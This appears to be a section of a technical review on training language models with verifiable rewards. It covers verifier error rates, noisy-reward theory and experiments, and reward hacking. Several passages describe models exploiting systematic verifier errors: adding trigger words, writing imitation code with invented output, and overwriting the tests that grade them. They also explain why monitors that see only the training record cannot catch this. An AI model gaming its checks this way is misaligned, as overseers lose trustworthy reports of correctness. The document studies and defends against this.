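Q gives the reference probability 1 − d, and the ratio of Q to ν for the reference is (1 − d)p/π(r). All other texts in Q begin with h, and their ratio is p/π(h). Averaging the logarithms of these ratios and using log π(h) = log π(r) + S gives the formula.

The first term is the divergence for training on the reference alone. The other two are never positive, so a prefix with this fallback never makes the divergence larger than that. Suppose p is 0.0001 and −log π(r) is 100. Training on the reference then has a divergence of 90.8. If the prefix leaves half of the 100 for the model to write and the model succeeds 40% of the time, the divergence is 70.5. If the prefix leaves only a quarter and the model succeeds 70% of the time, the divergence is 72.9. The second prefix makes the task easier but gives a slightly higher divergence, because less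 of the text is the model's own.

This guarantee applies to the training texts and does not ensure that p will rise. Another of their results shows that when one such text replaces a failure in a group with no correct responses, the expected update follows the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)) minus this divergence. If the divergence is zero, the update serves only to raise the odds of success. Otherwise, it also pulls the model toward the reference's wording.

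In practice d is unknown, so Wang and colleagues learn which prefix lengths work well across all questions. A success earns more credit when the model had to write more of the solution itself. They trained two Qwen3 models and gave each 12 attempts at every problem in five competition sets. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average pass@12 was 64.0% with GRPO and 67.3% with prefixes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 62.7% and 70.0%. Inserting the complete reference whenever a group failed gave the smaller model only 56.7%, worse than GRPO without any reference. That supports the theory, but the five sets contain only about 150 problems, so the smaller model's gain over GRPO is five problems.

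### Wrong and incomplete references

All these methods raise the probability of agreeing with the stored answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose the stored answer to the tank question is 5 hours, because its author averaged the two times. The model reaches this answer after 70% of its flawed traces, 20% of its guesses and 1% of its sound traces, so p is now 0.41. The average advantage is +0.29 for a flawed trace and −0.40 for a sound one, so the model learns to average the two times, as the gradient argument predicts.

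If the author had instead mistyped the answer as 8/6, the model would almost never write it. A verifier would then reject every sample, and the question would have no effect. VeriFree's update would also be close to zero, because its weights are the probabilities the model gives to 8/6. Methods that maximise the bound on log p would still give 8/6 full weight after every trace, including the sound ones. This full weight lets them learn from questions that the model never gets right, but it also means they need cleaner data.

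The most harmful wrong references are thus those that match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the references replaced and 9.8 points lower with all of them replaced. For k above 1, pass@k fell below the base model's. A correction designed for random verifier errors failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

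An incomplete reference has subtler effects. If a question asks for every solution of x² = 4 and the stored answer is 2, the verifier rejects the full answer, 2 and −2, and training teaches the model to leave out −2. If the question asks for any one solution, training still makes −2 less likely, although it is as valid as 2. The reward rises as usual in both cases.

Such errors are common in some datasets. In the study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 62% of a sample of questions about writing database queries had annotation errors. When the researchers collected the model's "wrong" answers to use as noisy labels, 16.4% were actually correct, because the stored answer was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

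## Verifier errors that strike at random

A verifier can give wrong verdicts even when the reference answer is right. If these errors are random and the verifier still accepts a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones, raising the acceptance probability p also raises the correctness probability c. In theory such errors only slow training, but in experiments they often also lower the final accuracy, by amounts that vary widely between models.

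### How often verifiers err

The false positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of both.

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on a checker's settings. When an audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

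Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a few tests can miss a bug. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Gupta and Joshi report that 15.3% of one base model's programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The extended tests are also imperfect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined 2,821 such programs that had earned a reward during training and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct programs. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

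Model-based verifiers are usually biased toward accepting answers. The first two rows of the table come from Gupta and Joshi. The other rows come from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, who turned the scores of three reward models into accept or reject verdicts.

| Verifier | Task | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
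| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Some published figures are not error rates in this sense. *TinyV* (2025), a paper on the false negatives of answer checkers, is often quoted for a figure of 38%. According to Gupta and Joshi, this is the share of rejected responses that were correct. It implies a ρ⁻ of 63% if the model was right half the time, but 16% if the model was right 80% of the time.

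The error rates also depend on the questions and on the model that writes the responses. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. The verifier's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the responses got stronger.

### From error rates to the gradient

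An error is random if, once we know whether a response is correct, nothing else about the response or the question affects the chance of a wrong verdict. It is as if the verifier judged perfectly and then sometimes flipped its verdict by chance. A correct response then has an expected reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one has an expected reward of ρ⁺, so

p = c(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − c)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + Jc

where J is the Youden index. Since ρ⁺ and J don't depend on the model's parameters,

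∇p = J∇c

The update still points in the direction that raises c fastest, but it is J times as long.

If ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, then J = 0.5. For the tank question, with c = 0.29, the acceptance probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.345. Subtracting this baseline cancels the added ρ⁺. The average advantage is 0.7 − 0.345 = 0.355 for a correct response and 0.2 − 0.345 = −0.145 for a wrong one, half of the 0.71 and −0.29 that an error-free verifier would give. Of the accepted responses, 41% are wrong, but training on them still helps because the other 59% are correct, compared with 29% of all responses.

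In the one-logit model, where J has halved, a sample's average contribution to the gradient also halves, from 0.206 to 0.103, but its standard deviation rises from 0.19 to 0.22. Estimating the gradient with the same relative precision therefore takes about 5.4 times as many samples.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds another factor. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the errors multiply the GRPO gradient by J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation without errors and σ̃ is the standard deviation with them. For the tank question this is 0.5 × 0.454/0.475 = 0.48. If the error rates differ between questions, the gradients shrink by different factors, so training gives more weight to the questions that the verifier judges more reliably.

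### Rate or fate

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for the probability w = 1 − c of a wrong response. In their simplest model, with one logit and GRPO's advantages,

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ̃) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the step size. The factor J/σ̃ is the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses. The factor w²(1 − w)² already appeared in the one-logit model.

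Everything on the right except J is positive or has a fixed sign, so J alone sets the direction:

- If J is above 0, w falls toward 0 and the model learns.
- If J is 0, a correct response is exactly as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, and w has no tendency to move.
- If J is below 0, w rises toward 1 and training destroys the ability the model had.

With many possible responses, the right-hand side gains another positive factor. This factor is the sum of the squares of each correct response's share among the correct responses and each wrong response's share among the wrong ones. It changes how fast c moves but not in which direction. Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, noise affects the rate of learning, but c approaches 1 with or without errors.

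They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, but by their equation the delay grows as training proceeds. For the tank question with ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, reaching c = 0.90 takes 2.3 times as long as with an error-free verifier, and reaching c = 0.99 takes 4.9 times as long. Without errors, σ̃ shrinks as c approaches 1, and dividing by it speeds up late training. False negatives keep σ̃ from shrinking because the verifier still rejects some correct responses. Late in training, w therefore falls as 1/t instead of 1/t².

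### The code-generation experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on its tests and then flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. They trained for 1,410 steps using GRPO with groups of 8 and no KL penalty. The table gives the average accuracy of five runs on 594 other problems, which the base model solved about 12.8% of the time.

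| J | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance almost eliminated the model's ability to solve these problems. The experiment gives weaker evidence about where the runs would have ended with more training, because they all had the same number of steps and the noisy ones were behind when they stopped. Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

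*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) offers a better test, because training continued until the run with a perfect verifier had learned the task. Models trained on newly generated arithmetic problems for up to 500 steps, and accuracy with a perfect verifier rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors mostly only delayed learning. The exception was an OLMo model that ended with lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

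### Which kind of error costs more?

In the two code-generation runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say their late-time formula supports this, but it predicts the opposite, since false negatives, not false positives, slow the last stretch.

The early part of their equation fits the result better. For a given J, learning is faster when σ̃ is smaller. At an accuracy of 12.8%, a verifier with ρ⁻ = 0.7 and no false positives rejects almost everything, so σ̃ is 0.19. With ρ⁺ = 0.7 and no false negatives, σ̃ is 0.44, and learning is 2.3 times slower. The two values of σ̃ are equal at c = 0.5 for any J, and above that, false negatives slow learning more than false positives do. This comparison applies to GRPO, which divides by σ̃. Without that division, equal values of J give equal average updates.

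In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that false negatives reduce accuracy more than false positives do. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, varying both error rates from 0 to 50%, and fitted a quadratic formula to the final accuracies. But the formula hardly supports their claim. For the larger model, it predicts gains of 8.5 percentage points from 30% false positives alone and 7.8 from 30% false negatives alone. Gains from either kind of error are implausible and may come from the quadratic shape of the fit. For the smaller model, it predicts losses of 6.1 points from false positives and 2.1 from false negatives at the same rates. Rad and colleagues' equation would suggest this pattern, since the smaller model was also less accurate, but one run per setting is weak evidence.

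### Lower end points

Noise can change the end point if training includes a KL penalty. The optimal policy then multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β), so J = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β. For the tank question at β = 0.5, c ends at 0.53 instead of 0.75. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors likewise lower the fixed point of Mroueh's recursion, though it stays above the base model's success rate.

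This effect is tiny at the values of β that developers use. At β = 0.04, c for the tank question would exceed 0.9999 with or without the errors. When noisy runs end well below clean ones, the more likely causes are a limited number of steps and noise in the updates, which the equation for w leaves out.

Measured losses differ greatly between models. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The last column shows accuracy with a correction explained below.

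| Model and task | ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | J | No errors | Random errors | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 74.3% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.7% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

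With the same error rates, one model lost almost nothing on MATH and another lost more than half its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping, and that restoring clipping raised one noisy result by about 6 points. The training setup may therefore have caused some of the loss.

More computation makes up for only part of the loss. In the formula that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted for their larger model, raising both error rates to 40% subtracts 18 points, while each doubling of the number of responses per question adds 3.4 points. Training with 30% errors and 64 responses per question did beat training with a perfect verifier and 4 responses. Mitsuhashi and colleagues present the remaining gap as evidence against "rate, not fate", but they did not vary the length of training, which was a single pass through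 the data. However, they report that the training reward levelled off well before the end, so longer training might not have closed the gap.

In a smaller experiment, errors had little effect on training. Hou (2026, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on GSM8K for 80 steps. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. Two runs with 10% of the verdicts flipped kept 91% and 106% of that gain. Two runs with 30% flipped kept 61% and 83%, measured at step 60 on a different set of questions. The same 10% error rate did more harm when Hou used the verifier to pick the best of 32 responses, and 57% of the possible gain remained. Training averages over many verdicts, whereas a single false positive can decide which response gets picked.

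Hou argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation, together with the similar rescaling in the Adam optimiser, cancels the factor J exactly. That would be true if the errors multiplied every reward by J, but each reward is still 0 or 1, so the spread of the rewards does not shrink with the signal. El Mansouri and colleagues' formula implies that flipping 10% of verdicts would shorten the GRPO gradient for the tank question to 0.77 of its original length. Two noisy runs and one clean run are too few to detect a modest slowdown.

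### Errors per response and errors per question

Experiments also differ in whether they flip the verdict on each response separately or flip the verdicts on a question's whole group of responses together. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye that did both. Flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, whereas flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

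Hard questions are a likely reason. When all 16 responses in a group are wrong, a verifier that flips the whole group's verdicts accepts all of them, so the question still has no effect. If the verifier instead flips each verdict independently with probability 0.1, there is an 81% chance that it accepts at least one wrong response. When it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 3.9. Such updates cancel on average, but each one adds noise.

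In another study in the review, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even when the rewards on 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. With 50% flipped, where J is 0, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The theory describes only the average update, and a badly estimated step can lower c even when J is positive.

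Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared model families trained with noisy rewards and other weak supervision. They found that whether a model generalises depends on how soon its training reward stops rising. In the models that generalised, training reward and performance on other tasks rose together for a long time before the reward levelled off.

Real errors are often less random than in these experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's errors on eight responses to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. A test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, so the error never averages out. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests or extended ones as the reward. After 400 steps, the original tests had inflated the training reward by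 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems was only 0.2 points lower than with the extended tests. The harm is greater when a model can learn to produce whatever triggers the error.

The stated error rate can be higher than the real one. Earlier reports claimed that models learn almost as well from completely wrong reference answers as from correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes this, because some of the supposedly wrong answers in those experiments were right.

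### Rescaling the rewards

If both error rates are known, a simple calculation restores the average reward. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict, 1 or 0, with

(verdict − ρ⁺)/J

With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for a correct response and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier.

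The method doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong or reduce the noise. Subtracting the group mean removes ρ⁺, so the correction only multiplies each advantage in Dr. GRPO by 1/J. With one pair of error rates for all questions, this is the same as giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty and taking a larger step. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from stronger updates, which a developer could get without knowing the error rates. Removing a bias also can't explain why the corrected run of Llama-3.2-1B, at 68.5%, beat the run without errors.

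In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore subtract the variance that the errors add to estimate the standard deviation without errors, and divide by that instead. On GSM8K with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with rescaling alone and 77.9% with both changes. With a perfect verifier it scored 78.4%.

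The correction requires a positive J and a set of responses whose correctness is known. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K's training data, about 1,500 examples, and made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers. With this many examples, the estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value with 95% confidence, a relative error of up to 24% for their reward models. Such an error changes the strength of the update but not its direction. More seriously, answers with altered numbers may not resemble the model's own mistakes, and the verifier's error rates on those mistakes can change during training. With estimated error rates, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems.

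Other methods need less information. Gupta and Joshi describe one that uses only the false negative rate, which it estimates during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected responses. *TinyV* sends rejected responses to a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and uses its verdicts directly, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) estimates no error rates. It trains only on rejections that are very likely to be right, and doesn't treat acceptance as proof that a response is correct. This fits test suites that rarely reject correct programs but often accept wrong ones.

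## Verifier errors the model can learn to exploit

The model can't exploit random errors, but many real errors depend on features of the response. For example, a judge may accept any number close to the right one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calls an error systematic if it depends on the question and the response, and not only on whether the response is correct. The model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so a verifier's error rates can change during training even if the verifier stays the same. When the model learns to get wrong answers accepted, correctness can fall while the reward keeps rising.

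### Correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses

Moya and colleagues divide responses into three groups: correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response. If f is the probability of an accepted error, then

p = c + f

Average acceptance never falls under gradient flow, but this earlier guarantee doesn't limit how p divides between c and f, because both groups earn the same reward.

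Let q = f/p be the error share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Then c = p(1 − q), and its rate of change is

dc/dt = (1 − q) × dp/dt − p × dq/dt

The term with dp/dt is the correctness the model gains as acceptance rises. The term with dq/dt is the correctness it loses if accepted responses shift toward errors. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if this loss exceeds the gain at some moment. This is because c can fall only while the parameters are moving, and under gradient flow any movement raises p.

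### A path on which correctness rises and then falls

Suppose the model can write only three texts in reply to the tank question, each with its own logit. The first adds the rates and reaches 8/5 hours, with probability 0.29. The second averages the two times and answers 5 hours, with probability 0.35, and the verifier wrongly accepts it. The third adds the times and answers 10 hours, with probability 0.36, and the verifier rejects it.

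The table follows exact gradient flow, in which one unit of time is roughly one gradient step of size 1. The last column shows what c would be if training reached the same p by reweighting the base model.

| Time | Correct, c | Accepted error, f | Rejected | Acceptance, p | c under reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.640 | 0.290 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.117 | 0.883 | 0.400 |
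| 11 | 0.381 | 0.551 | 0.068 | 0.932 | 0.423 |
| 100 | 0.312 | 0.681 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.450 |
| 500 | 0.220 | 0.779 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.453 |

Correctness peaks at 0.381 around time 11, is back at 0.29 around time 150 and approaches 0 in the limit. The reward rises throughout.

At first, both accepted texts take probability from the rejected one. But the more probable of two equally rewarded texts also grows relative to the other, as with the two correct texts in the earlier example, and log(f/c) grows at the rate (1 − p)(f − c). At time 0, rising acceptance adds 0.036 per unit of time to the probability of a correct answer, and the shift toward the accepted error subtracts 0.003. By time 100, rising acceptance adds only 0.00002 and the shift subtracts 0.0005. As the rejected text disappears, the gain shrinks with the square of that text's probability, while the loss shrinks only in proportion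 to it. In this model, an accepted error that starts even slightly more probable than the correct text therefore eventually replaces it.

If the starting probabilities were swapped, with 0.35 for the correct text and 0.29 for the accepted error, the reward curve would be identical, but the error's probability would peak at 0.381 and then fall, while the probability of a correct answer would approach 1.

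Error rates measured before training do not predict this outcome. At the start, the verifier accepts 0.35/0.71 = 49% of wrong responses, so J is 0.51. If the errors were random, that J would let correctness rise toward 1. By time 100, the verifier accepts 99% of wrong responses, because nearly all those the model still writes are of the kind the verifier accepts.

Under pure reweighting, by contrast, the error share stays at 0.55, and c rises to 0.45. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues use this constant share as the neutral case between two accounts of wrongly rewarded behaviour, that the trained model inherits it from the base model and that training amplifies it. The share is constant only within each question. When pooled over many questions, it can change even under reweighting, because acceptance rises more on some questions than on others.

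### Hack bias and leakage

In a neural network, the larger group doesn't always win, because a parameter change that helps one group may also help or hurt another. Moya and colleagues work out the general condition. Let g_c, g_f and g_r be the averages of ∇log π over correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The log-ratio of errors to correct responses has the gradient g_f − g_c. The parameters move along ∇p, which by the earlier identity is p(1 − p) times the contrast between accepted and rejected responses. Multiplying the two gives

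d/dt log(f/c) = p(1 − p) × [(g_f − g_c)·(g_c − g_r) + q‖g_f − g_c‖²]

The error share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the term with q the hack bias. It is never negative and grows with the error share, because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how often they occur among accepted responses. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. For example, learning to set out an answer neatly might make correct responses more likely, but increase the probability of accepted errors even more. Leakage can also be negative, which counteracts the hack bias. In the three-text example, leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the error share grows whenever it exceeds one half.

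In other settings, a smaller error share can be enough. Moya and colleagues built an artificial task with eight questions and 48 possible responses to each, small enough to calculate every gradient exactly. With p = 2/3 and an error share of 0.3, the hack bias started at 1.2. They varied only the features of the rejected responses, which changed the leakage. When leakage started at +1, correctness rose briefly and soon declined. At −1 it rose for longer before declining, and at −3 it rose throughout. All three runs began with the same acceptance probability and error share, so measuring those two quantities could not have distinguished them.

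They also tested a language model, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters, on a task of replacing six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve digits in the answer. Every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the verifier accepted wrong answers copied from the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of test answers that the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began, and at that point accepted wrong answers were already more common than correct ones. The experiment shows that GRPO can amplify an error the model already makes, but not that the model would have found the error without the fine-tuning.

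### Delay, plateau or collapse

The harm from a systematic error depends heavily on its pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers and changed a perfect verifier in one way at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 500 new questions. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
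|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain conversational word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain technical word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic rejections of correct answers mostly delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid being rejected. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the task. OLMo learned to produce answers whose language the detector misidentified.

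Wrongful acceptances were worse. When the verifier counted near misses as correct, it was accepting almost every response by about step 50, and accuracy stopped rising because nearly all the rewards were equal. Accuracy also plateaued with the conversational word, because the model added it to otherwise normal solutions. With the technical word, the model began to write imitation computer code and make up the output instead of calculating, which destroyed its accuracy. These patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

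The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict the model's final accuracy. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. Final accuracy was lower than when it accepted near misses on both sides, especially for OLMo, apparently because training now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

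The paper proposes two better predictors, both measurable before training if a perfect verifier is available for a sample. One is how often the base model produces the trigger. The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing it would have under a perfect verifier. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than the others. About 60 OLMo runs each used a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and triggers with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative one mostly died out. Four of the runs illustrate this:

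| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as the product of the two numbers, but a product doesn't fit these runs. The run with the product closest to zero, −0.008, showed no visible harm, while the runs with products of −0.017 and +0.011 both showed visible harm.

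Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage may die out because correct responses without the trigger are more common at the start. Every response with the trigger earned 1, but so did correct responses without it, and the three-text example suggests that gradient training would favour whichever kind was more common. The paper's explanation is that the true reward doesn't reinforce these triggers, but training never used the true reward. A model also can't exploit a trigger that it never writes. One instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the technical word during training, and it learned as well as with a perfect verifier.

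### A leaky test suite that did little harm

In Zhang's experiment with the MBPP programming problems, the leaky original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. Zhang had registered the comparison in advance and set 1.5 points as the largest loss of accuracy that would count as negligible. The upper confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points.

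The share of accepted programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. These programs came mostly from problems that Zhang had identified beforehand by running 16 of the base model's programs per problem through both sets of tests. On those problems, 45.9% of accepted programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

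Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. Samples from three untrained models support this. In 9 of the 11 most persistent cases, the untrained models' accepted errors gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. In the largest case, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one program that passed. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, although for one of them the statistical test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

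### Why the results differ

In the arithmetic experiments, one habit earned a reward on every question. A gap in the tests for one MBPP problem rewards a particular bug in that problem, and the same bug usually earns nothing elsewhere. The model therefore had no general trick to learn. (Whether many questions reward the same mistake matters a great deal once they share parameters.)

Accepted errors were also a small minority in Zhang's runs. Only about half of the 15% were really wrong, so correct programs outnumbered accepted errors by more than ten to one overall, though not on the problems where the verifier accepted errors most often.

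The two experiments also differed in how much improvement verifier errors could take away. Zhang's models gained only about 2 points on the other problems, whichever tests they trained on, while the arithmetic models gained 65 points or more with a perfect verifier. Zhang's result doesn't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be over a third of the gain. It shows that these tests did little damage to small models in short runs, but it is weak evidence about training that improves a model a lot.

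Whether a verifier's errors are artificial or natural only partly explains the harm they do. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against a model-based judge on MATH collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly onto outputs that contained no solution. In another study, the model could overwrite the tests that graded it. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. When six models were first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the cheat, two were cheating within 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. This fits both experiments but is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows everything that triggers a real verifier's errors.

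### What the verdicts cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record is not enough to identify wrong answers that the verifier accepts, even if it contains every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient.

A monitor that uses only the training record cannot reliably detect whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose the same training program runs in two worlds, with the same verifier and the same random draws. Every response the verifier accepts is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The program receives the same verdicts in both, so it makes the same updates and samples the same responses, and the records are identical at every step. The monitor must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

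Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help a monitor identify which ones. If we label each accepted response as correct or wrong and then swap all the labels, both labellings fit the record. Any conclusion the monitor reaches about a response is therefore wrong under one of them. A monitor that guesses at random is still wrong at least half the time under one of the two.

The same swap shows that no method using only the record can be guaranteed to lower f without lowering c. Swapping the labels doesn't change the record, so the method would still lower the probability of the same group, and that probability would now be c.

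This applies to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues show that if training starts at the base model, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β, and f can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. This limits the damage, but at typical values of β the limit is too loose to be useful. In the three-text example, it is above 1 at β = 0.04, and guaranteeing a change in f below 0.1 would take a β of 18. A penalty that pulls the ratio of two accepted responses' probabilities back to its value in the base model can also do harm if training has already shifted that ratio toward the correct response.

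These worst-case results cover every labelling that fits the verdicts. A monitor that can add fractions can detect that 5 hours is the wrong answer for the two pipes, but that knowledge comes from outside the verifier.

### Auditing accepted responses

An audit supplies outside information by using a more reliable method to check whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate ∇f, the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. Moving directly against ∇f could also slow the growth of acceptance or suppress correct responses that resemble the errors. They therefore remove the part of ∇f that lies along ∇p and subtract λ times the remainder from the ordinary update. This correction has no immediate effect on p, so it raises c by as much as it lowers f.

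At the start of the three-text example, f rises at 0.047 per unit of time and c at 0.033. The correction stops f from rising once λ reaches 0.94. With λ = 2, f falls at 0.053 and c rises at 0.133, while p rises at 0.080, the same rate as without the correction.

The theorem requires accurate audits that cover every accepted error the policy still produces. Partial audits can work if the errors they catch point in roughly the same direction as the errors they miss. The result also describes only the current policy, so keeping the error share low over time requires the correction to stay strong as the policy changes. If the verifier also rejects some correct responses, their probability might drop, and total correctness could then fall even while f falls.

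In the digit-replacement task, the correction raised correctness to 97.2% when Moya and colleagues audited every accepted response, about 293 audits per run. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses, correctness reached 95.2% with 72 audits. Subtracting the estimate of ∇f without removing anything gave a similar final result (98.4% with full audits) but worked more slowly. After 5 of the 20 rounds, correctness on a separate set of questions was 65.6% with this simpler method and 85.0% with the full one. The task probably makes partial audits look more effective than they generally are, because copying the hint was the main accepted error and a few examples were enough to find its direction.

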